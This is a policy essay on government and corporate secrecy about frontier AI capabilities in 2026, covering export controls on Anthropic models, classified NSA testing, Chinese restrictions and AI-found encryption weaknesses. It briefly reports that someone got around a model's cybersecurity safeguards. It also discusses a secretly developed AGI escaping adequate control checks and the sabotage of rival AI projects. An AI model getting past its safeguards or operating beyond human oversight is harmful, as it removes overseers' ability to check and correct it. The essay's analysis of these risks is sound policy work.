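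On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict access to leading AI models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

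Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to stop the model from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. It called the order disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

The order lasted less than three weeks. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes a second letter, on 26 June, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June. A July column in Business Standard says that Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected partners. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic chose to keep the limits, as it has done with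 its other Mythos models.

The order fits neither reason for secrecy very well. Anthropic had already advertised the models, so the order did not hide what they could do, and switching them off probably made them look more impressive. The order also did little to prevent theft of the weights because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the weights of such models stay on American servers and only access crosses the border. Cutting off access does stop distillation, but the letter relied on a different danger. One of its two legal grounds was the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models.

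It treated Anthropic's staff differently. Foreign researchers who had helped build the models suddenly could not use them, as if they had lost a security clearance. This would make theft by insiders somewhat harder, but nationality is a crude way to decide whom to trust.

It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. Mondaq says it was new to treat access to a model as an export, and to treat a model itself, not just its weights or source code, as something the department controls. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that under the export rules, technology counts as exported to a foreigner when someone releases it to them. Each answer from a model is plainly a release, but the letter restricted the models without saying which answers contained controlled technology. The department had previously said that potential access to information does not count as release. The essay suggests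 the government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so the Commerce Department had to find other legal grounds for its letter.

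This is the closest the United States has publicly come to classifying AI progress. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the government has classified a company's model or training methods. But it can classify the results of its own tests, which measure how capable a model is, because it produces those results.

The order doesn't say that the secrecy is meant to avoid alarm, and there are other possible reasons for it. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to pass. A cyber test might also describe weaknesses in real computer systems, which attackers could exploit. These are good reasons to hide the questions and the detailed findings, but weaker reasons to hide an overall score or the threshold above which the NSA considers a model dangerous.

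The government then kept the rules secret too. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not say what the voluntary framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A coalition from the left and the right wanted it made public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

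In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not tell in mid-October which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the result a de facto licensing system. It is hard to see how publishing the procedure, including how many days the NSA spends testing a model, would help a Chinese developer or anyone else steal or copy one.

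The government also began to publish less about what models can do. In November, the Associated Press reported that the small federal centre that evaluates AI models had stopped publishing its research (Independent en Español carried the article in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's safety reports had suddenly stopped. White House officials had also recently asked the centre's staff to report to them informally, and critics feared that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. But the centre may simply have had trouble producing reports, because it had lost staff, had no permanent director and received only $10 million a year. Nothing in the article suggests that officials wanted to keep China from learning about American progress.

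In early December the NSA did the opposite and disclosed an achievement without its method. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. The warning gives banks and governments a reason to replace their encryption, and leaving out the details keeps attackers from copying the technique. But every rival also learns from the warning that there is something to find, which raises Choi's question, "If you can do that, why not me?" The officials presumably thought the warning was worth this risk because people won't replace their encryption over a danger they don't know about.

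### China's discussions about its own models

China has discussed similar restrictions. In July 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting access to the country's best models. The officials also considered using national security law to prosecute people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

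According to the July column in Business Standard, the Ministry of Commerce was considering export bans, and officials wanted to limit who could invest in AI start-ups. Moonshot AI already needed approval to take foreign venture capital, and China had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up. Limits on investment serve secrecy against theft because a foreign owner could learn a company's methods without stealing anything.

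Chinese legal scholars had met a few months earlier to discuss a law that could limit public release of the most advanced systems to China, or forbid it altogether. If millions of people in China could use a model, American analysts would soon know how good it was. Withholding the model from the public could hide its capabilities, provided that the company and its employees kept quiet.

Either option would stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models. This would make the models much harder to copy and, whatever Beijing intended, deprive American analysts of their best evidence about Chinese progress.

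The motive is uncertain. According to the column, governments have often used security as an excuse to protect their own industries, but China has also used cheap, open models to extend its influence, and it would be giving that up. The official meetings came just after the American order, so officials may have been copying or responding to it. The scholars seem to have met before the order, so at least some of the thinking had other causes. As of July, all of this was discussion except the intervention in particular investments.

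### From protecting methods to hiding results

People sometimes cite the danger of theft to justify hiding much more than a thief could copy. In November 2026 Amy Kremer, chair of the American campaign group Humans First, argued that spies could learn a lot without stealing a model. "You can just find out what they're working on," she said in Mint's *AI national security threat*. She also mentioned companies' partners and adversaries, and concluded that this information should not get out.

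Kremer was speaking after authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and had photographed another room used for sensitive meetings. A recorder can't copy weights, and although it might pick up a method if someone explained one, executives are more likely to discuss plans, results and launch dates. If the allegations are true, the engineer was at least partly seeking information about achievements.

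Kremer is right that spies want this information, but it does harm mostly by alarming rivals. An argument for hiding a company's projects therefore needs evidence about how rivals react, which examples of stolen trade secrets don't provide. Closer scrutiny of foreign employees, the measure her group's concerns suggest, also wouldn't affect what companies themselves announce.

Harris and Harris better explain how theft is linked to capability level. Security professionals they interviewed described a realistic scenario in which China sees an American company getting close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, then sabotages the company and lets its own developers finish the work. Aschenbrenner's remark about China's limited spying also implies that China's noticing progress would trigger theft, since he expects the most extreme operations to start once China understands what is at stake.

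If they are right, alarm can increase s in the earlier formula, T = (W − s)/e, as well as e. Suppose a company can stop a state's ordinary operations but not its top-priority ones. The rival has 24 months of work left, and a successful theft would save it 12. An unalarmed rival fails to steal the model and needs 24 months. An alarmed rival steals it and needs 12 months at the same level of effort, or 6 if it also doubles its effort. Hiding the capability level therefore gains 12 to 18 months, whereas preventing alarm gained at most 12 in the original example.

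This is a respectable argument for hiding results to prevent theft, but it applies only to a company with fairly good security. A state that can break in with an ordinary operation can do so without being alarmed first, and a spy who can copy the code can usually read the test scores too. The leading American companies are reportedly at or just below RAND's third security level, which is too low to stop such operations reliably. Harris and Harris also think that China has already penetrated the companies. If so, hiding results from the public would leave China better informed about American AI than American voters are, and possibly better informed than the American government, which Harris and Harris say has poor knowledge of what the companies have built.

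The common measures serve the two reasons to very different degrees.

| Measure | Secrecy against theft | Secrecy against alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Yes, against insiders | Slightly, because fewer people leak results |
| Isolated networks | Yes, for weights and code | Hardly, because anyone can repeat a score in conversation |
| Ban on publishing methods | Yes | Hardly |
| Ban on publishing results | Hardly | Yes |
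| Secret budgets | Indirectly, because spies have fewer clues about where to look | Yes, until large data centres reveal the spending |
| Withheld releases | Yes against distillation, no against theft of weights | Only if the developer keeps quiet about the model |
| Classified evaluations | Only for technical details in the findings | Yes, unless the developer publishes its own results |

A ban on publication needs two rows because methods and results often appear in the same paper. An official who bans a whole paper to protect the method also hides the result, perhaps without deciding to.

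The last two measures can prevent alarm only if the developer cooperates. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but reported in its own paper that the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Classifying a government test of the same model would therefore have kept little secret.

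## Measures that serve one reason and harm the other

A government that wants to protect a lead in AI has to choose between measures that can undermine one another. Visible security may alarm the rival it keeps out, and a public report of a model's abilities may attract thieves. Hiding those abilities, however, weakens agreements between rivals and leaves fewer people in the country able to object.

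### A lockdown that rivals can see

In the earlier illustration, a lockdown that prevented theft but doubled the rival's effort left the rival 12 months from parity, the same as theft alone. That comparison treats both harms as certain. Suppose instead that theft has probability p without a lockdown, and that a lockdown prevents it but has probability q of alarming the rival into doubling its effort. The rival then needs an average of 24 − 12p months to reach parity without the lockdown and 24 − 12q months with it, so the lockdown is worthwhile if theft is more likely than alarm.

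The best argument for a lockdown is that theft is probably more likely than alarm. The leading American companies reportedly can't reliably stop a state agency's ordinary operations, and a rival that already spends heavily on AI has less room to react. If speed rises only with the square root of effort, alarm also harms the leader less, and a lockdown is worthwhile as long as theft is at least about three-fifths as likely as alarm.

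But no real lockdown would stop every theft. A lockdown that cut the chance of theft from 80% to 30% would lengthen the lead only if it had less than about a 59% chance of making the rival double its effort, assuming the rival's speed rose in proportion to its effort.

The best argument against a lockdown is that a rival can treat it as evidence of a breakthrough. How much the rival learns depends on what else could explain the new guards and clearances. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20% chance that an American company is close to a decisive breakthrough. If companies lock down 90% of the time when they are close to one and 10% of the time when they aren't, a lockdown should raise the analysts' estimate to 69%. If companies that aren't close lock down 60% of the time instead, the estimate should rise only to 27%.

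A government can avoid much of the conflict by tightening security early and at every company, before there is a breakthrough to hide. But the companies then work under the restrictions for longer. If the restrictions slow work to 90% of normal speed, each company loses another 1.2 months of progress by starting a year earlier. That seems a fairly small loss if the alternative is a sudden lockdown that looks to rivals like the announcement of a breakthrough.

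### Publishing the level and guarding the method

A developer can publish how capable its models are while keeping its weights and methods secret. This gives up the secrecy meant to avoid alarming rivals. In return, governments get time to prepare, rivals are less likely to overestimate the leader, and limits on the pace of development become easier to sustain because each side can see whether the other is keeping to them.

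Capability reports are the simplest way to do this, but developers usually write their own and publish them when they release a model. A law can require more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they explain what kind of material they removed and why. The law thus lets officials learn about risks from a company's internal use of its models without revealing them to rivals abroad.

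Embedded evaluators could shorten the deployment lag further, because they work inside the company and can test a model long before its release. Amodei asked for them in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting them and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They also mention critics who think government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading companies.

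An evaluator has to run tests on a model and see how fast it is improving, but doesn't need a copy of the weights or the code behind them. The evaluator could report only whether the model had passed an agreed threshold, and a rival would learn much less from that than from a full set of scores. Frequent reports matter more than detailed ones for pacing, because quarterly reports give a company up to three months to cheat.

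The best objection to embedded evaluators is that each one is another insider who could leak secrets. Trust is also harder to build between states than between companies. The Chinese government has little reason to believe an evaluator whom the US government approves, and the US government would probably regard a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI as a spy. Embedded evaluators therefore look more useful for pacing among American companies than for an agreement with China.

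### The encryption warning of December 2026

The NSA's warning about encryption is a recent test of this approach. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency issued it on 2 December 2026, alongside a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but they expected criminals and American adversaries to obtain such capabilities eventually.

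Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained a little more. The table shows how much a rival could learn from the two companies.

| Question | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| What is wrong? | The underlying mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet has weaknesses |
| Which systems are affected? | No names, but not the post-quantum standards, which the government chose to resist future quantum computers |
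| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| How did they find them? | Nothing |
| When? | "In recent months", with no exact dates |

A rival learns from this to examine the mathematics of older systems rather than spend time on the software that runs them or on the new standards. It also learns that two companies succeeded independently, which suggests that any developer with a strong enough model might do so too.

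Withholding the dates does little to protect the method, but the dates could help a rival work out how far ahead the companies were and how quickly their models were improving. Withholding them therefore fits the aim of avoiding alarm better than that of preventing theft. The companies didn't give a reason, and they may simply have been cautious.

The best argument for the warning is that it could speed up the replacement of weak encryption. An executive order in June had given American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems. After the discoveries, OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027.

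A warning helps only if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a warning organisations would take 48 months to upgrade and a rival would find the weakness in 36, leaving the organisations exposed for 12 months. If the warning halved both times, the rival would succeed after 18 months and the upgrades would finish after 24, so exposure would fall to 6 months. But if the rival took 18 months and the upgrades took 36, exposure would rise to 18 months. With the rival at 18 months, the warning reduces exposure only if organisations finish upgrading in less than 30.

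Upgrades can't protect messages that a rival has already stored, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A rival that finds the weakness after everyone has upgraded could still use it on those messages, so the warning gives the rival a lasting reason to look for it.

Silence might not have kept the American discoveries secret for long. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect information against future computers. They rated 25 of these critical. The report suggests that Chinese researchers were already using AI to look for encryption weaknesses. It doesn't show that Chinese models could have made the American discoveries,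 because some weaknesses are much harder to find than others and the American ones concern older encryption.

Rumours had also started before the government's warning. According to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly keeping major cryptographic discoveries secret. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that people on social media then claimed Anthropic had broken an important encryption algorithm. Elon Musk said he had heard that a leading company had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects bank accounts and many other services. Anthropic's share price rose 15%.

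On 30 November Anthropic published the papers it had been preparing, which were much less dramatic. One described a faster way for quantum computers to attack some of the problems behind two post-quantum standards, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses. A US official confirmed that the weaknesses behind the government's warning were a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

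People disagreed about whether Anthropic should have published its papers sooner. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that everyone who had kept them secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thinks that commentators should have waited for the disclosure, and that responsible disclosure remains essential. I think Glazer is right about these papers, because they gave an attacker nothing practical to use. But Anthropic needed time for outside experts to confirm that. The rumours may also have spread partly because Anthropic and other companies really did have other secrets.

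Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped it attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to withhold its methods only when publishing them could do harm. This is a sensible rule, but it lets a rival infer from Anthropic's silence that a discovery is dangerous.

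### Whether disclosure tells spies what to steal

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* suggests that someone could steal any code-breaking algorithms the companies discover. Such an algorithm is much easier to steal than a large model's weights, because a mathematician could write it down or explain it to someone. Until the warning in December, a spy at OpenAI or Anthropic might not have known to look for one. The warning also made clear that the secret existed in several places. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

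The reply is that the warning also reduces what a thief can do with the algorithm. Suppose that without a warning, the chance of theft is 30% and the algorithm stays useful for 48 months, so the expected loss is 14.4 months of use. If the warning raises the chance of theft to 50% but people replace the weak encryption within 24 months, the expected loss falls to 12 months. With these numbers, the warning does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of theft above 60%.

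This reply doesn't work for most AI capabilities. If a company announces that its model can do the work of AI researchers, nobody can upgrade their own software to make stolen weights useless. The announcement makes theft more attractive without reducing the damage it would do. The objection to disclosure is therefore much stronger for a general-purpose model than for a flaw in encryption, and a developer with such a model should improve its security before it announces anything.

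When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their discoveries, they also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A spy could infer from this which models matter most, but could probably have guessed that anyway.

### Proving a claim without giving away the method

A rival may also doubt a disclosure. AI companies have often exaggerated, and a government could invent a breakthrough to make a rival waste money, as the United States tried to do with missile defence. The encryption episode shows several ways to make a claim more believable, but all of them can leak information.

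Anthropic gave drafts of its papers to outside cryptographers, more than 20 of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group confirmed that the attack was real in theory but fell far short of breaking current standards. Independent experts are more credible than the company, but they had to see the methods to judge them, so each reviewer was another person who could leak them.

On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he had received a briefing on the main paper, and he posted a hash of its title, which is a short code calculated from the text. A good hash can't be reversed, but people can test a guess at the text by hashing it and comparing the codes. By the next morning somebody had found the title. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, which would have made guessing impractical.

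A developer could use the safer version to prove later that it had made a discovery by a certain date. It would publish the hash now and reveal the text and the random characters once the danger had passed. But a hash doesn't prove that the discovery works. To prove that, the developer has to demonstrate a result. A company that could break RSA, for example, could publish the prime factors of a number that nobody else can factor. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, and they would reveal little about the method. Similarly, an embedded evaluator could give a model new problems and confirm that it had solved them, without learning how the company trained it.

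Actions that take a lot of effort are also persuasive. Companies wouldn't normally rush to replace their encryption to support a bluff, and the software developer Filippo Valsorda called the NSA's statement "not business as usual". But actions can reveal details that a careful statement leaves out. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. They may have been following general advice, but a code-breaker looking for a place to start would surely notice the announcement.

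NSA guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, without claiming that anyone had broken or weakened them. A reader can't tell which methods, if any, are compromised. An evaluator could protect a developer in the same way by reporting on a broad range of capabilities at regular intervals, so that the timing of a report reveals nothing.

### Hiding the level and being found out

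The best argument for hiding a capability level is that delaying a rival by even a few months could give the leader time for safety work. In the earlier example of a rival with 24 months of work left, hiding a capability for six months postponed parity from 12 months to 15. But the delay is worth less if discovering the capability late would alarm the rival more than discovering it early.

Suppose the leader's concealment makes the rival angrier or more frightened, so the rival triples its effort when it finds out instead of doubling it. It then needs 6 + 18/3 = 12 months, and the leader gains nothing from secrecy. If the rival quadruples its effort, it needs only 10.5 months, and the leader would have done better to disclose.

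Nobody knows whether late discoveries cause stronger reactions. Hiroshima shocked Stalin despite years of spy reports, so giving a rival information gradually doesn't always prevent a shock. A rival that learns very late may also decide it can't catch up. The possibility of a bigger shock is a reason to doubt that secrecy gains much time, but only a weak reason to expect it to lose time.

ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays a related concern from Axios that governments and companies have to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. Gradual disclosure may reduce panic because a series of small announcements gives people time to adjust, but it also gives a rival several chances to notice.

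### Deterrence by sabotage

Hiding progress also conflicts with the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* for preventing any one country from dominating AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states will deter each other by threatening to use cyberattacks or physical sabotage to disable any rival's project that comes close to superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) quotes their objection that a crash programme "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

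This kind of deterrence works only if each side can tell how far the other has got. Suppose a government would sabotage a project if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that the project was close to superintelligence. If it knows exactly how far each project has got, it attacks only those that really are close. If it knows nothing about their progress and puts the chance at 30%, it attacks every time, and seven attacks in ten hit a project that wasn't close. If it puts the chance at 10%, it never attacks, and the one project in ten that is close goes ahead unopposed. Secrecy can therefore cause both needless attacks and failures of deterrence.

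Security against theft makes it harder for rivals to judge a state's AI capabilities, because a spy who could steal a model could also report how good it is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but strong enough security would also keep out the foreign spies on whom deterrence depends. States could resolve this conflict by disclosing their capability levels to each other through inspections or official channels while keeping the weights secure. But rivals would have to believe the disclosures, and embedded evaluators face the same problem between states.

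A leader might still prefer to hide how close a project is to winning, because a rival that knew this exactly would also know when to attack. Harris and Harris fear that China would first steal what it needed. Secrecy could protect the project through the dangerous last months, but a rival that expects to be denied information may attack earlier, while it still has some idea of what it is attacking.

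Several experts at RAND doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work. They argue that cloud computing spreads AI work over many places, so there may be no single site to disable, and that states struggled to find out how far their rivals had progressed even with nuclear weapons. Arnold also doubts that outsiders can judge AI progress. If these critics are right, hiding the level of progress sacrifices less, because the deterrent it undermines was already unreliable. But it would still make a mistaken attack more likely.

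### Oversight at home

A policy that keeps Beijing uninformed about AI development also keeps American voters uninformed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He worries that a company could develop artificial general intelligence and use it to speed up its own research while almost nobody outside knows. Too few people would then be checking whether the AI was under control, and many of them would have strong reasons to continue the project. The small group in charge could also gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

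The usual reply is that a government can assign oversight to people with security clearances. Members of Congress, inspectors and selected scientists could see the results in secret, as they do for intelligence operations and nuclear weapons. This would keep the results from China while still holding the company accountable.

This reply answers Kokotajlo's concern about power better than his concern about safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each independent reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a company's plan for controlling its AI and a 1% chance of leaking the secret. Keeping the group of reviewers small limits the chance of a leak, but it also limits the chance that someone notices the flaw.

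| Number of reviewers | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Ten cleared reviewers would probably miss the flaw, while a hundred would almost certainly find it, but at least one of them would probably leak. Reviewers who share an employer or a professional background would be less likely to find the flaw than the table suggests, because they would tend to miss the same things. The table also treats every leak as equally harmful. If reviewers see only test results and safety plans, a leak would alarm the rival but give it little to copy, so a government that mainly fears theft can use many more reviewers.

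Overseers with security clearances also depend on the honesty of the people they oversee. The rigged missile-defence test of 1984, for example, reportedly misled Congress. Outsiders can check a public claim against other evidence, but cleared overseers may have only the project's own account.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group suggests that a compromise is possible. Anthropic showed its work in confidence to a few outsiders, who then told the public how serious it was. But the group examined only the papers that Anthropic chose to share. It asked AI companies to report in future what they tried to break, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Those reports would reveal a good deal about the companies' capabilities but very little about their methods. They would also help defenders, who need to know which systems have survived a serious attack.

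### When the two reasons agree

Preventing theft and avoiding alarm are both reasons to hide everything when a rival can copy quickly and isn't yet alarmed. Such a rival has enough computing power to run stolen weights at once, and money and people that it hasn't yet committed to AI. In the earlier illustration, preventing either theft or alarm alone would gain the leader 6 months, while preventing both would gain 18.

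| | Rival can copy quickly | Rival can't copy quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet alarmed | Hide weights, methods and capability level | Hide mainly the capability level |
| Already alarmed | Guard weights and methods, and disclose the level if that supports pacing or deterrence | Little to gain from either kind of secrecy |

A rival that lacks the chips to copy a model today may buy or make them later, and could then run weights it had already stolen. Guarding weights is therefore worthwhile in all four cases if the model will still be valuable when the rival gets its chips.

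Even when a rival is calm and can copy quickly, the two reasons for secrecy stop supporting the same measures if the leading developer has conspicuous security, sells the model, or has promised a rival to slow down and needs to show that it has. To protect against theft without alarming rivals, a developer has to keep the model in-house and say nothing about it.

Keeping a single capability secret can also serve both reasons after a rival has become alarmed about AI in general. Before the rumours of late November 2026, foreign governments knew that American models were good at mathematics but may not have known that the models could find weaknesses in the encryption people were using. Hiding both the method and the discovery kept code-breakers from copying the method or looking for it. The secrecy also left banks and hospitals with no new reason to replace the encryption.
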